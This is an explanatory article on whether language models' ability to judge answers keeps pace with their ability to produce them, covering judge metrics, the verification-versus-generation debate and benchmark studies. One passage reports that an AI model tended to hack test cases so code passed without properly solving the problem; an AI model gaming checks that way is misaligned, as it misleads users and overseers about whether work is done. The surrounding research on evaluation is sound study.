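# Will language models' ability to judge answers keep pace with their ability to produce them?

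## What do generation and evaluation ability mean, and how is the gap between them measured?

A large language model is a computer program trained on a very large body of text to continue a piece of writing. It can answer a question, and it can also judge whether an answer from another source is right. Developers now rely heavily on the second ability to score other models on tests, pick the best of several attempts at a problem, and provide the signal that guides further training, mainly because human graders are slow and expensive. The practice spread after *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena* (Zheng, Chiang and colleagues, 2023) reported that OpenAI's GPT-4 agreed with human preferences more than 80% of the time, about as often as the humans agreed with one another.

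Answering and judging draw on much the same knowledge, but they are different tasks, and a model can improve at one more than at the other. "Evaluation lag" means that a model's judging is worse than its generation, or improves more slowly. Researchers disagree about whether judging will lag as models become stronger and, if so, whether methods that need no answer key from outside the judge can prevent it. Much of this disagreement is about measurement, because some of the usual measures can move in opposite directions on the same model.

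### Producing an answer and judging one

A language model writes one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. At each step it computes a probability for every token in its vocabulary, selects one, adds it to the text and repeats the process with the longer text. On harder questions it usually writes out intermediate steps, called a "chain of thought", before answering. Reasoning training, a later stage that usually uses reinforcement learning, teaches it to do this at length. Token selection normally involves some chance, so the same model can answer the same question correctly on one attempt and wrongly on the next.

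A language model judges answers the same way it produces them, by generating text, but from a different prompt. *A Survey on LLM-as-a-Judge* (Gu, Jiang and colleagues, 2024) formally describes judging as combining the material to be evaluated with a context, mostly instructions, and letting the model generate the evaluation as a continuation. A typical prompt, from *When Does Verification Pay Off?* (Lu, Teehan and colleagues, 2025), tells the model to act as a teacher marking a student's answer. It supplies the question and the answer, asks for step-by-step reasoning about the facts and the logic, and requires a single final word, "correct" or "incorrect". Generator and judge are therefore roles, and one model can fill both. Some researchers call the generator a "solver" and the judge a "verifier", "validator" or "evaluator". The answer being judged is called the candidate.

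In pointwise judging, a judge gives a score or verdict on a single candidate answer. In pairwise judging, it picks the better of two, sometimes with the option of a tie. Gu and colleagues cite evidence that models and humans agree more closely on pairs than on scores. But the number of possible pairs grows with the square of the number of candidates, and the order of the answers can change the verdict. When Zheng and colleagues swapped the positions of two similar answers, GPT-4 gave a consistent verdict in only 65% of cases, and the other two judges they tried did worse. Lin, Wei and colleagues (2025) point out in *Do Before You Judge* that a pairwise judge also has to solve something like a multiple-choice question, which may confound comparisons of its judging ability with its generation ability. They therefore use pointwise verdicts, as do most of the measures below.

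The judge may also receive a reference answer to compare with the candidate, written by a person, another model or the judge itself. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) recommends references particularly for factual tasks, where the judge may lack reliable knowledge, but they can help even when the judge has the knowledge it needs. Zheng and colleagues describe an elementary mathematics problem that GPT-4 could solve but misjudged because the candidate answers misled it. On ten mathematics questions, with each pair of answers shown in both orders, GPT-4 declared a wrong answer correct in 14 of 20 trials. Having it reason first reduced the failures to 6, and giving it a reference reduced them to 3. The sample is tiny and the model is old, but judges still make this kind of mistake.

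Often no reference answer exists, and judging is then called reference-free. For example, *UQ* (Nie, Liu and colleagues, 2025) collects 500 Stack Exchange questions that had gone unanswered for at least two years, so a judge has no answer key for them. The best-known way to improve reference-free judging is self-reference, in which the judge first answers the question itself and then uses its own answer as the reference.

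### How to score a judge

A judge without the answer key accepts or rejects each candidate answer, and an experimenter who has the key calculates two rates. The true positive rate (TPR) is the share of correct candidates the judge accepts, and the false positive rate (FPR) is the share of wrong candidates it accepts. If *p* is the share of all candidates that are correct, which is the generator's accuracy, then the share the judge accepts is *a* = *p* × TPR + (1 − *p*) × FPR. The other common measures can be calculated from these quantities.

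| Measure | Formula | Meaning |
|---|---|---|
| Judging accuracy | *p* × TPR + (1 − *p*) × (1 − FPR) | share of verdicts that are right |
| Precision | *p* × TPR / *a* | share of accepted candidates that are correct |
| Recall | TPR | share of correct candidates that the judge accepts |
| F1 | 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall) | harmonic mean of precision and recall |
| Balanced accuracy | (TPR + 1 − FPR) / 2 | average of the success rates on correct and on wrong candidates |
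| Cohen's kappa | (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement) | agreement beyond luck: 0 is chance level, 1 is perfect |

For accept-or-reject verdicts, the chance agreement in the last row is *a* × *p* + (1 − *a*) × (1 − *p*). This is the rate at which the judge would match the key if it accepted the same number of answers at random.

Accuracy, precision, F1 and kappa all depend on *p*, so they change when the mix of candidates changes, even if the judge treats correct and wrong candidates exactly as before. *Balanced Accuracy* (Collot, Fraser and colleagues, 2025) gives an example with two judges that look for rule-breaking responses in a set of 1,000, of which 8.3% break the rules. The first judge catches 76% of the violations and clears 85% of the harmless responses, while the second catches 57% and clears 92%. The second judge scores higher on plain accuracy, 90%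 to 85%, and on F1, although it misses nearly half of the violations. A judge that flagged nothing would score higher still on plain accuracy, at 91.7%. On balanced accuracy, the first judge scores higher than the second, 81% to 75%.

Collot and colleagues favor balanced accuracy for choosing judges because it reflects how much of a true difference between models a judge detects. If two models differ by ten percentage points in how often they break the rules, the difference measured using a judge will on average be ten points multiplied by the judge's true positive rate minus its false positive rate, a quantity called Youden's J. Balanced accuracy is (J + 1)/2, so it ranks judges in the same order as J. In 100,000 simulated cases, balanced accuracy identified the judge that ranked models best 75% of the time, compared with 68% for accuracy and 62% for F1. This supports using balanced accuracy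 when the goal is to compare models, but someone deciding whether to trust an answer the judge accepted still needs to know the judge's precision.

Many developers validate a judge with a simpler measure, how often it agrees with human labels. *Reliability without Validity* (Norman, Rivera and Hughes, June 2026) tested this practice with 21 judges from nine providers, three benchmarks and about 541,000 verdicts. The judges chose between two answers, so random guessing would agree with the label about 50% of the time. Kappa corrects for this by scoring chance agreement as 0 and perfect agreement as 1. On JudgeBench, where the labels rest on objective correctness, GPT-4o agreed with the label 66.7% of the time, but its kappa was only 0.31. Claude Opus 4.6 agreed 95.6% of the time, with a kappa of 0.88. Averaged over all the judges, raw agreement exceeded kappa by about 24 points on JudgeBench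 and 10 on RewardBench, a benchmark of preferred and rejected answers.

On the third benchmark, MT-Bench, raw agreement exceeded kappa by 34 to 41 points, which Norman and colleagues make their headline result. Much of this excess probably comes from difficulty with ties, because their raw agreement leaves out the pairs that humans called a tie, while kappa appears to include them. Chance correction alone would not explain it. With three roughly balanced labels, chance agreement is about one third, so 85% agreement would give a kappa of about 0.78, far above the 0.38 to 0.51 that they observed. Chance agreement is also lower with three labels than with two, so for the same level of agreement, chance correction alone should produce a smaller excess on MT-Bench than on the other two benchmarks. The JudgeBench and RewardBench numbers are mostly close to what chance correction predicts, and they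 are enough to show that chance inflates raw agreement. *LLM-as-a-Judge in Healthcare* (2026) cites a similar medical example, with 0.80 agreement and a kappa of 0.59 where one rating category dominated.

Two other results from Norman and colleagues are reasons not to rely on a single measure of a judge. Llama 3.3 70B ranked fifth of the 21 judges on MT-Bench but twentieth on JudgeBench. Qwen 3 8B gave almost exactly the same verdicts when rerun, yet it had the strongest bias of any judge towards answers in one position, so repeatability is not evidence of correctness. The researchers also switched off or limited built-in reasoning in the models that have it, so their figures may not reflect how those judges perform in normal use.

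Norman and colleagues recommend reporting kappa as the main figure. Collot and colleagues object that chance correction is irrelevant when the truth is known, and that kappa can fall sharply when one class is rare. The objection seems right for judges that can be checked against an answer key, and the two underlying rates are more informative there than any single summary. Kappa is more useful when the labels come from human raters who may be mistaken.

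### Three quantities with one name

Davidson, Surina and Gulcehre (2026) complain in *The Future of Facts* that researchers refer to "the" generation-verification gap in very different settings without a shared vocabulary. Researchers also calculate the gap differently, using the word for at least three quantities.

The simplest measure of the gap is how often a model judges correctly minus how often it answers correctly. Nie and colleagues measured both on 500 questions from Humanity's Last Exam, a very hard test with known answers, and had each model judge the other models' answers without seeing the answer key. Judging accuracy rose faster than answering accuracy from weaker models to stronger ones. But when most answers are wrong, a judge can score well by rejecting nearly everything. If 10% of the answers are right, rejecting all of them is 90% accurate. Davidson and colleagues correct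 for this by subtracting the score a judge would get by always giving the more common verdict. They also note that the choice of wrong answers affects how hard judging is, since "Banana" is easier to reject as the capital of France than "London".

A second quantity is coupling, which asks whether a model judges well on the same questions that it can answer. A model might answer 80% of questions and judge 80% of candidates correctly, a difference of zero, and still fail on entirely different questions in the two roles. To measure coupling, Lin and colleagues record for every question whether the judge model answers it correctly (*G*), whether its verdict on another model's candidate is right (*J*, not to be confused with Youden's J) and whether that candidate is correct (*A*). The plain correlation between *G* and *J* can mislead. Questions that the judge can answer also tend to be questions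 that the other model gets right, and a judge that leans towards acceptance will look good on those whatever it knows. So they compute a partial correlation, which removes the linear influence of *A*:

*r*(*G*,*J* | *A*) = [*r*(*G*,*J*) − *r*(*G*,*A*) × *r*(*J*,*A*)] / √[(1 − *r*(*G*,*A*)²) × (1 − *r*(*J*,*A*)²)]

A value of zero means that a model's ability to answer a question has no linear relation to its success in judging a candidate answer, once that answer's correctness is held fixed.

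The same idea has older and looser versions. *Benchmarking and Improving Generator-Validator Consistency of Language Models* (2023) starts from whether a model approves of its own answer, and *RankAlign* (2025) uses the correlation between the scores a model gives to many candidate answers as generator and as judge. Those scores should not match perfectly. *Improving LLMs via Validator-to-Generator Alignment* (2026) observes that a judge should rate "heart attack" and a rarer name for the same condition equally highly, but a generator will naturally produce the common name more often.

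The third quantity is the generation-verification gap, which *Mind the Gap* (Song, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) defines as the accuracy of a generator's answers after a judge has filtered or reweighted them, minus their accuracy before. In the paper's experiments, a model produced 128 answers to each question, scored them, and kept those above a threshold. A generator that is already 99% accurate can gain at most one percentage point this way, so the paper also defines a relative gap, which divides the improvement on each question by the improvement still possible.

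Verifier gain, from Lu and colleagues, is a close relative: precision minus generator accuracy. Putting in the formulas from the table gives

gain = *p* × (1 − *p*) × (TPR − FPR) / *a*

The gain is positive whenever the judge accepts correct candidates more often than wrong ones, which is a weak requirement. However good the judge is, the gain shrinks towards zero as *p* approaches 1. Lu and colleagues intend it to predict the improvement from drawing answers repeatedly until the judge accepts one. Across 144 pairings of generator and judge, it tracked the real improvement more closely when they allowed ten attempts than when they allowed three. The prediction assumes that new attempts differ from earlier ones. If a generator always solves half of the questions and never solves the other half, resampling cannot improve its results, even though precision may be well above 50%, and the judge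 is useful only for withholding answers.

*Shrinking the Generation-Verification Gap with Weak Verifiers* (Saad-Falcon, Buchanan and colleagues, 2025) uses the same phrase with the sign reversed. It defines the gap as the share of questions for which at least one of several attempts is correct, minus the share for which the judge picks a correct one, so a large gap means the judge often misses correct answers. From here on, the phrase has Song and colleagues' meaning, under which a large positive gap means that judging adds something generation alone lacked. This is the opposite of evaluation lag, so a headline such as "the gap grows with scale" reports an improvement but is easy to misread as a warning.

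### Rising accuracy with falling gain

An invented example shows how far these measures can diverge. A generator answers 1,000 questions and gets 500 right. Its judge accepts 475 of the correct answers (95%) and 200 of the wrong ones (40%), so 775 of its 1,000 verdicts are right, and 475 of the 675 answers it accepts are correct (70%). A stronger generator gets 900 right, and its judge accepts 855 of the correct answers (95%) and 60 of the wrong ones (60%). This second judge accepts a larger share of wrong answers, yet 895 of its verdicts are right, and 855 of the 915 answers it accepts are correct (93%), because the generator gave it fewer wrong answers to judge.

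| | Weaker generator | Stronger generator |
|---|---|---|
| Generator accuracy | 50% | 90% |
| True positive rate | 95% | 95% |
| False positive rate | 40% | 60% |
| Judging accuracy | 77.5% | 89.5% |
| Precision | 70.4% | 93.4% |
| F1 | 80.9% | 94.2% |
| Balanced accuracy | 77.5% | 67.5% |
| Cohen's kappa | 0.55 | 0.38 |
| Judging accuracy minus generator accuracy | +27.5 points | −0.5 points |
| Verifier gain | +20.4 points | +3.4 points |

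The second judge accepts a larger share of the errors it sees, even though its accuracy and F1 are much higher than the first judge's. A judge that accepted every answer would beat it on both measures, with 90% accuracy and an F1 of 94.7%. The second judge rejects 45 correct answers and catches only 40 wrong ones, so its verdicts are now slightly less accurate than the generator's answers. That is evaluation lag by the simplest definition. Filtering with this judge still produces a positive gain, so a positive gain doesn't prove that judging has kept up.

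A falling gain also doesn't prove that the judge has become worse. If the second judge had kept the first one's false positive rate of 40%, the gain would still have dropped to 5.5 points, because a generator that is right 90% of the time leaves little to improve. So about 15 of the 17 points lost come from the generator's higher accuracy, and 2 come from the judge's higher false positive rate. Someone who reads only the accepted answers now finds errors in 6.6% of them, down from 29.6%.

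Only the rise in the false positive rate from 40% to 60% is a sign of trouble, and it has two possible causes. The second judge may accept wrong answers more readily, or it may be equally strict but face harder cases, since, as Song and colleagues remark, the few errors a very accurate generator makes are likely to be subtle. An experimenter has to give both judges the same candidate answers to tell these causes apart.

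## Is judging an answer easier than producing one?

Evaluation lag runs against the common intuition that checking work takes less effort and skill than doing it. Davidson and colleagues sort tasks into three classes, each with different grounds for the intuition. In computational tasks, such as puzzles, proofs and programs, testing an answer may be faster than finding one. In factual tasks, recognizing a name is easier than recalling it. In aesthetic tasks, many people can recognize great writing or painting, though few can produce it.

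### Puzzles and sums

Someone solving a Sudoku may have to try many digits and backtrack, but checking a filled grid only requires confirming that it keeps the printed clues and that every row, column and box contains each digit once. A computer solves an ordinary puzzle almost instantly, so the difference matters mainly for larger grids, where known solving methods become drastically slower while checking stays fast.

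Computer scientists compare solving a problem with checking a solution by using two classes of problem, P and NP. A program can solve any problem in P in "polynomial time", meaning that the time needed grows no faster than some fixed power of the problem's size. For problems in NP, a program can check a proposed solution that quickly. Bonato explains in *The P vs NP problem* that every problem in P is also in NP, because whoever finds the answer has also checked it. Most computer scientists believe that some problems in NP can't be solved in polynomial time, but no one has proved this.

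For other tasks, checking an answer is no easier than producing it. The AI researcher Jason Wei, in *Asymmetry of verification and verifier's law* (2025), gives the example of adding two 900-digit numbers, where checking the sum takes about as much work as computing it. Wei also lists cases where judging is harder. Fact-checking an essay can take longer than writing it. Proposing a diet of bison and broccoli takes one sentence, but finding out whether it is healthy would take years.

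### The case for an advantage in judging

Despite these exceptions, Wei thinks the asymmetry is common and useful enough to largely determine what AI will learn to do. Wei's "verifier's law" holds that the easier it is to check solutions to a task, the easier it is to train AI to produce them, and that AI will solve every task that is both solvable and easy to check. A task is verifiable to the extent that people agree on what a good solution is, a check takes seconds, many checks can run at once, the result correlates closely with the solution's quality, and the check can rank solutions instead of only passing or failing them. Finding the smallest hexagon that holds 11 unit hexagons meets all five conditions, and Google's AlphaEvolve has made progress on problems of this type by guessing and checking on a large scale. Andrej Karpathy, another AI researcher, also treats verifiability as the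 best predictor of what AI can learn.

Verifier's law is mostly about checks that exist outside the model. People can create such checks in advance. An answer key makes a competition problem trivial to mark, and a thorough set of tests makes a program nearly as easy to check. But these checks don't show that a model can judge well without them. If the law is right, training will improve models' answers fastest on tasks where an outside check is easy to run, and their ability to judge answers without a reference may or may not improve too.

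Program tests also show how hard it is to design a check that matches what people want. A computer can confirm in seconds that code passes its tests, but the code may still be wrong. Jan Leike, who researches alignment (making AI systems act as people intend), recalls in *Alignment is not solved* (2026) that Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 3.7 had a strong tendency to hack test cases, that is, to make them pass without properly solving the problem.

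Leike made the broadest case that judging is easier than producing in *Why I'm optimistic about our alignment approach* (2022), which calls "evaluation is easier than generation" a very general principle. In Leike's examples, spectators can tell who is winning a match they could never play in, shoppers can compare phones they could not build, and employers can assess their staff in a small fraction of the time the work takes. If the principle holds for research, people can leave much of the work to AI and spend their time checking it.

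The example closest to research is peer review at NeurIPS, a large machine learning conference. Leike estimates that a paper takes more than 1,000 hours to write and 12 hours to review, with four reviewers spending three hours each. When the conference had two committees review the same papers, they agreed on acceptance or rejection 77% of the time. But if each committee accepts about a quarter of the papers, they would agree 62.5% of the time by chance, so Cohen's kappa, which measures agreement beyond chance, is about 0.39. Twelve hours of review therefore provides a fair amount of signal, but also a lot of noise. Two committees can also agree and both be wrong about the science, and Leike claims only that judging is easier than producing when the task is to write a paper that gets into NeurIPS.

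Leike also names exceptions. Buyers cannot judge nutritional supplements without laboratory equipment, and low-quality products flood the market. Signing one's name is easier than telling whether a signature is genuine. Code that may be malicious is a harder case, because a reviewer cannot safely run it, and rewriting it from scratch could be easier than finding a hidden flaw. When the audience raised similar examples in the talk *Supervising AI on Hard Tasks*, Leike replied that what matters is whether the principle fails for the work people care about, and maintained that it holds for academic research.

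### A counterexample from computer science

John Wentworth, also an alignment researcher, argues in *Verification Is Not Easier Than Generation In General* that the intuition comes from a biased sample. People who think about P and NP consider problems whose solutions are easy to check by definition. Wentworth calls it "rather a less impressive claim" to say that judging is easier than generating among those problems.

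Wentworth's counterexample is the task of writing a computer program that halts, meaning that it eventually stops. Writing one is trivial, but judging whether an arbitrary program halts is impossible in general, as Alan Turing proved in 1936. One version of the proof, in Scientific American, supposes that a general method exists. A short program could then use the method to find every halting program up to 100 times its own length, run them all, and output a number that none of them outputs. But the short program halts and is itself one of those programs, which is a contradiction. Rice's theorem extends the result to every non-trivial property of what programs do. The newsletter Computer Things notes that this rules out a perfect bug finder, although checks for particular kinds of program remain possible.

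Several readers objected in the comments on Wentworth's post. One replied that a judge doesn't have to handle every possible program, because it can reject any that doesn't obviously halt and ask for another. A second suggested requiring the generator to supply a proof along with the program. Wentworth answered that asking again is less promising against an adversary, who will look for answers that fool the judge. The commenters also pointed out that confirming a specific security flaw is easy once somebody has found it, but confirming that a program has no flaws is much harder.

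Multiplying two large primes gives an example for each of the two positions. Cook (2024) points out in *Asymmetric generation / verification costs* that recovering two 1,000-digit primes from their product is practically impossible, while confirming a proposed pair takes a split second. Another of Wentworth's commenters observes that if the task is instead to write down a product of two large primes, anyone can do it by multiplying two primes, but a judge who sees only the product would have to factor it. If the generator also provides the two primes, judging is quick again.

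Leike's principle and Wentworth's objection are therefore compatible. Whether judging is easier than generating depends on what the question asks for, what the judge receives along with the answer, and how many answers are right. If only one answer is right, a judge that can produce it can check any candidate by comparing the two, so judging can't be much harder than generating. This method doesn't work when many answers are right. For example, a judge that can write a program that halts may still be unable to tell whether someone else's program halts.

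### Can models create what they cannot assess?

The evidence is weakest for matters of taste, which usually have many acceptable answers. Davidson and colleagues cite earlier experiments in which models preferred the output of stronger models to their own, much as readers can admire prose they could not write. But without an objective standard, nobody can say how often these preferences are right.

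*The Generative AI Paradox* (2023), by Peter West, Ximing Lu and colleagues, named the opposite idea, that models can create what they cannot assess. It hypothesizes that if a person and a model produce equally good work on a task, the person will understand such work better by a clear margin. The experiments define understanding as either choosing the right answer from a list or answering questions about a text the model has written.

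West and colleagues ran GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 on 13 language datasets, including dialogue, summarization and commonsense reasoning, and paid crowdworkers to do the choosing tasks and rate the written answers. On 10 of the 13, at least one model wrote better answers than people did but was worse at choosing from a list, and on 7 this was true of both models. When asked to choose the right summary of a news article, GPT-4 was correct every time if the alternatives were off topic but only 19% of the time if they were subtly wrong, while people's accuracy stayed high. The models also often gave wrong answers to questions about passages they had just written, and people reading the same passages did better.

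These results show that a model judges less well than we would expect of a person who writes as well as it does, not that it judges worse than it generates. In the image experiments, the generator and the judges were different systems, and the judges were more accurate than the generator, though less accurate than people. The language tasks also favored generation. A model continuing a conversation could write any sensible reply, including a safe one, but when judging it had to choose among replies the researchers had prepared. GPT-4 is also long out of date, and current models may not fail in the same ways. West and colleagues suspect that the gap comes from training, which directly rewards models for reproducing text and rewards understanding only where it helps with that.

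### Recalling facts and recognizing them

Factual tasks are better suited to a controlled test, because each answer is right or wrong and researchers can trace it to particular training sentences. Davidson and colleagues expect recognition to be easier for a model than recall, partly because the model only has to choose between two words, "true" and "false". To recall an answer, it has to choose a sequence of tokens from its whole vocabulary, and it can get any of them wrong. A model that gets each token right 90% of the time would produce a six-token name correctly only 53% of the time.

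Outsiders can't tell how often a real fact appeared in a model's training data, so Davidson and colleagues invented 150 facts in six categories, including medicine and politics. For example, one fact was that Hoibalbali cures a disease called Blue Striped Axzazari. They trained eight open models on ten paraphrases of each fact. The models were a smaller and a larger version of each of Gemma 3, Qwen 3, Phi-4 and Llama 3.2, and had between 3 and 14 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model). After each pass through the paraphrases, the researchers asked the models to supply answers and to judge proposed ones, using questions that never appeared in training. They also asked control questions, such as whether Hoibalbali cures malaria, and confirmed that the models had not simply learned to say yes to the invented names.

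During this first phase, acquisition, the models consistently learned to judge a fact before they could state it. For a while, they judged facts with accuracy well above chance but could recall almost none. This gap shrank with more training, faster in the larger models, but never closed in the smaller version of Phi-4. The training loss, the measure of error that developers normally watch, did not show when the gap opened or closed.

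In the second phase, continual learning, the researchers trained the models further on about 1,000 sentences of unrelated facts. The models' recall of the invented facts collapsed. Their accuracy at judging declined more gradually and then leveled off, at a higher point in larger models and in those trained longer on the invented facts.

In the third phase, updating, Davidson and colleagues replaced the answer in every training sentence with a new one. The models then gave the new answer and almost never the old one when asked to state the fact, but they accepted both when asked to judge, which the researchers call a "multi-verse" state. None of the new sentences marked the old answer as wrong, and real news of a change seldom does either.

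All three results would make sense if the models' verdicts depend partly on familiarity. A model may accept a pair of names simply because it has seen them together, both before it can produce the answer and after it has lost that ability. But it can't use familiarity to tell a current fact from an outdated one. The experiment used small models and short, repetitive sentences added late in training, so it does not by itself show how larger models learn real facts.

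To study larger models, Davidson and colleagues tested the GPT 5.4 and Gemini 3 families on S&P 500 closing prices, basketball scores and winning lottery numbers from 2002 to 2024. The media cover stock prices most heavily and old lottery numbers hardly at all. The models could neither recall nor recognize the most obscure facts. They could recognize but not reliably recall facts with somewhat more coverage, and could do both for recent, well-covered facts. They could not reliably recall winning lottery numbers from any year.

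A basketball example shows what the difference means in practice. Alice and Bob disagree about the final score of a game in 2013, and Alice is right. On games from that period, GPT 5.4 recalled the score correctly 50% of the time, accepted the true score 80% of the time and rejected a false one 88% of the time. If its verdicts on the two claims are independent, the possible outcomes are:

| Outcome | Calculation | Probability |
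|---|---|---|
| Accepts only Alice's score | 0.80 × 0.88 | 70.4% |
| Accepts only Bob's score | 0.20 × 0.12 | 2.4% |
| Accepts both | 0.80 × 0.12 | 9.6% |
| Accepts neither | 0.20 × 0.88 | 17.6% |

The dispute stays open 27% of the time. When the model does side with one person, it sides with Alice 97% of the time.

Some of this advantage comes from guessing, since a random guess is right half the time on a true-or-false verdict but almost never on an exact score. Youden's J corrects for this by subtracting the false positive rate from the true positive rate, which gives 0.80 − 0.12 = 0.68. If the model guesses whenever it doesn't recognize a score, J estimates the share of scores it recognizes, which is still about 18 percentage points higher than the share it recalls.

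However, the same correction removes nearly all of the average advantage across the three kinds of fact. In the next table, the first three columns of figures come from Davidson and colleagues, and the last is calculated from those three.

| Model | Recall | Accepts true statements | Rejects false statements | Youden's J |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT 5.4 | 45% | 82% | 64% | 0.46 |
| GPT 5.4 mini | 30% | 71% | 54% | 0.25 |
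| GPT 5.4 nano | 0% | 49% | 29% | −0.22 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 65% | 82% | 83% | 0.65 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 62% | 89% | 75% | 0.64 |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite | 36% | 78% | 56% | 0.34 |

Judging accuracy exceeds recall by 28 points for GPT 5.4 and 18 for Gemini 3.1 Pro without the correction, which shrinks both differences to about one point or less. The corrected differences may be small partly because the false stock prices were within 2% of the true ones, and rejecting those takes a nearly exact memory. Recognition has an advantage for facts a model has partly learned, but averaging over such varied facts hides it.

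The smaller models in each family were trained to imitate larger ones, a process called distillation. Davidson and colleagues report that distillation widens the difference between judging accuracy and recall, to 39 points for GPT 5.4 nano. But nano recalled nothing and judged worse than chance, so the wide difference doesn't show that it judges well. The kinds of errors also changed, which is more informative. Gemini 3.1 Pro was about equally good at accepting true statements and rejecting false ones, while the smallest Gemini model was 22 points better at accepting true ones. Nano often declined to state a fact it did not know, but none of the models ever declined to judge whether a statement was true.

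Longer reasoning did not help much. When Davidson and colleagues raised the reasoning effort from low to medium, recall stayed the same, as expected if the models had never stored the missing facts. Overall judging accuracy changed by at most four points, but the GPT models accepted more statements as true. GPT 5.4 mini accepted 91% of true statements, up from 71%, and rejected 43% of false ones, down from 54%.

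These commercial models also confused old and new answers. When asked whether a song held a certain place in the Billboard chart in a given week, they were worse at rejecting the song that had held that place a week earlier or later than at rejecting a random song from the top ten. A second model is not an independent check either, since GPT 5.4 and Gemini 3 Flash both accepted the same false stock price about 3.3 times as often as they would have if their errors were unrelated.

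Song and colleagues, by contrast, found no improvement from filtering when they tested Qwen 2 models on Natural Questions, a set of factual questions. Davidson and colleagues attribute this to the models having seen these facts often enough to recall them as well as they recognize them. Another reason may be that Song and colleagues had each model judge its own answers. A model already finds its own wrong answers plausible, so they are probably harder for it to reject than errors inserted by a researcher. Davidson and colleagues note that their tasks and those of West and colleagues belong to different classes, but they don't otherwise explain why the two sets of results are opposite.

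### Which tasks favor the judge

Judging has the largest advantage over producing when the answer contains the information needed to check it. A judge can, without repeating the original search, check a filled Sudoku grid, a pair of prime factors or a formal proof that a computer can verify line by line. Consistent with this, Lu and colleagues found the largest gains from judging in mathematics and logic. But a judge benefits only if it carries out the check instead of relying on a general impression.

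With facts, judging has a smaller and less stable advantage over producing. The advantage is largest for facts the model has seen often enough to recognize but not to recall. It disappears once the model knows the facts well, and becomes a disadvantage when a familiar answer is out of date. In open-ended work, producing an answer may be easier than judging one, because the generator can choose any acceptable answer, while the judge has to assess the one it is given and may have to rule out every possible flaw.

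Many test questions ask only for a short final answer, such as a number, and these are more like the 900-digit sum than the Sudoku. An answer of "17" usually contains nothing to check, so a judge with no answer key has to solve the problem itself, and its verdict depends heavily on whether it can. A full written solution lets the judge check individual steps, but a persuasive wrong solution can also mislead it.

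## Are better generators also better judges?

Developers often choose a judge by how well it answers questions. That is reasonable only if models that answer well also judge well, and two benchmarks gave conflicting results on this. *JudgeBench* (Tan, Zhuang and colleagues, 2024) found that a model's success at judging answers was "highly correlated" with its success at solving the same problems. *MR-GSM8K* (Zeng, Chen and colleagues, 2023) found that models with similar scores on school mathematics differed widely in how well they could grade solutions.

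### Two benchmarks in conflict

JudgeBench consists of 350 pairs of answers to hard questions in general knowledge, reasoning, mathematics and programming. GPT-4o wrote both answers in each pair, one right and one wrong. To find such pairs, Tan and colleagues had GPT-4o answer each question several times and dropped the questions it always got right or always got wrong. The judge sees each pair in both orders and gets no credit if its two verdicts conflict. A judge that guessed at random each time would therefore score about 25%, though Tan and colleagues treat 50% as random guessing.

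They also had four models solve the questions themselves:

| Model | Solving, all | Judging, all | Solving, math | Judging, math | Solving, coding | Judging, coding |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 54.6% | 56.6% | 58.9% | 75.0% | 73.8% | 59.5% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 64.6% | 64.3% | 60.7% | 66.1% | 88.1% | 64.3% |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 57.7% | 56.9% | 67.9% | 69.6% | 66.7% | 50.0% |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 40.3% | 47.1% | 37.5% | 64.3% | 64.3% | 26.2% |

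(The paper seems to have swapped Llama's solving scores for mathematics and reasoning, since the printed figures are impossible with the number of questions in each subject. The table above corrects this.)

The overall solving and judging scores have a correlation of 0.99, but this covers only four models, and the totals hide large differences between subjects. All four models scored higher at solving than at judging in programming, but did the reverse in mathematics. If each model's scores in the four subjects are counted separately, the correlation across the 16 pairs is only about 0.2. The prompt also told the judge to write its own answer before comparing the two candidates, which probably ties judging more closely to solving than asking only for a verdict would.

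MR-GSM8K contains about 3,000 worked solutions to grade-school word problems, slightly fewer than half of them correct. A small mathematics model wrote the solutions, and trained annotators checked the steps. The judge has to decide whether each solution is right and, if not, find the first wrong step and explain the mistake. A solution that reaches the right answer through faulty reasoning counts as wrong. DeepSeek-V2 and Claude 3 Sonnet were close to GPT-4 at solving such problems, but as judges they scored 29.8 and 23.5 out of 100, compared with 50.5 for GPT-4 Turbo.

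These scores combine three measures:

MR-Score = *w*₁ × max(0, MCC) + *w*₂ × (share of wrong solutions whose first error the judge finds) + *w*₃ × (share whose first error it finds and explains)

MCC, the Matthews correlation coefficient, measures how closely the verdicts match the truth, with 0 for chance and 1 for perfect agreement. Zeng and colleagues chose the weights partly to widen the differences between the models' scores. The published scores fit weights of 0.2, 0.3 and 0.5, so the verdict counts for only a fifth of the total. But the weighting doesn't explain the whole gap, because the models also differed on verdicts alone, with an MCC of 0.63 for GPT-4 Turbo, 0.49 for DeepSeek-V2 and 0.30 for Claude 3 Sonnet.

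Claude 3 Sonnet erred mainly by being too strict. It rejected 90% of the wrong solutions but accepted only 35% of the correct ones. The prompt encourages this by asking the judge to find the errors "that led to the incorrect solution" before the judge has decided whether the solution is incorrect. When Zeng and colleagues added three marked examples to the prompt, two of them correct solutions, Claude 3 Sonnet accepted 88% of the correct solutions but rejected only 45% of the wrong ones. An experimenter who tried only one of these prompts could easily have mistaken the prompt's effect for a lack of ability in the model.

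The worst failures came from models trained specifically to solve mathematics problems. WizardMath accepted nearly every solution, right or wrong, and MetaMath-70B rarely gave a usable verdict. Zeng and colleagues conclude that such models had mastered reasoning only superficially. A simpler explanation is that narrow training had left them unable to follow instructions for a different task. If so, their scores are weak evidence of their ability to judge solutions.

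### From whole models to single questions

Lin and colleagues tried to resolve this conflict with a larger study. They had 11 judges from the Llama, Mistral, Gemini and Gemma families assess answers from three weaker models. The 21 subtasks were 14 academic subjects from the multiple-choice test MMLU-Pro, three sets of mathematical word problems and four sets of chatbot conversations. Each subtask had 100 questions, and each judge assessed three answers per question.

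Models that answered more questions correctly were usually better judges too, as measured by F1 score, although the trend was weaker for most of the conversations. Each model also judged better on the questions it could answer itself. On MMLU-Pro, Llama 3.1 405B had an F1 of 89% on those questions and 33% on the rest.

That difference is weaker evidence than it seems that judging depends on knowing the answer, because F1 also depends on the share of candidates that are correct, which is usually lower on questions that a strong judge answers incorrectly. Suppose a judge accepts 95% of correct candidates and 50% of wrong ones, whether or not it can answer the question itself. Its F1 is 92% if four in five candidates are correct and 48% if one in five is.

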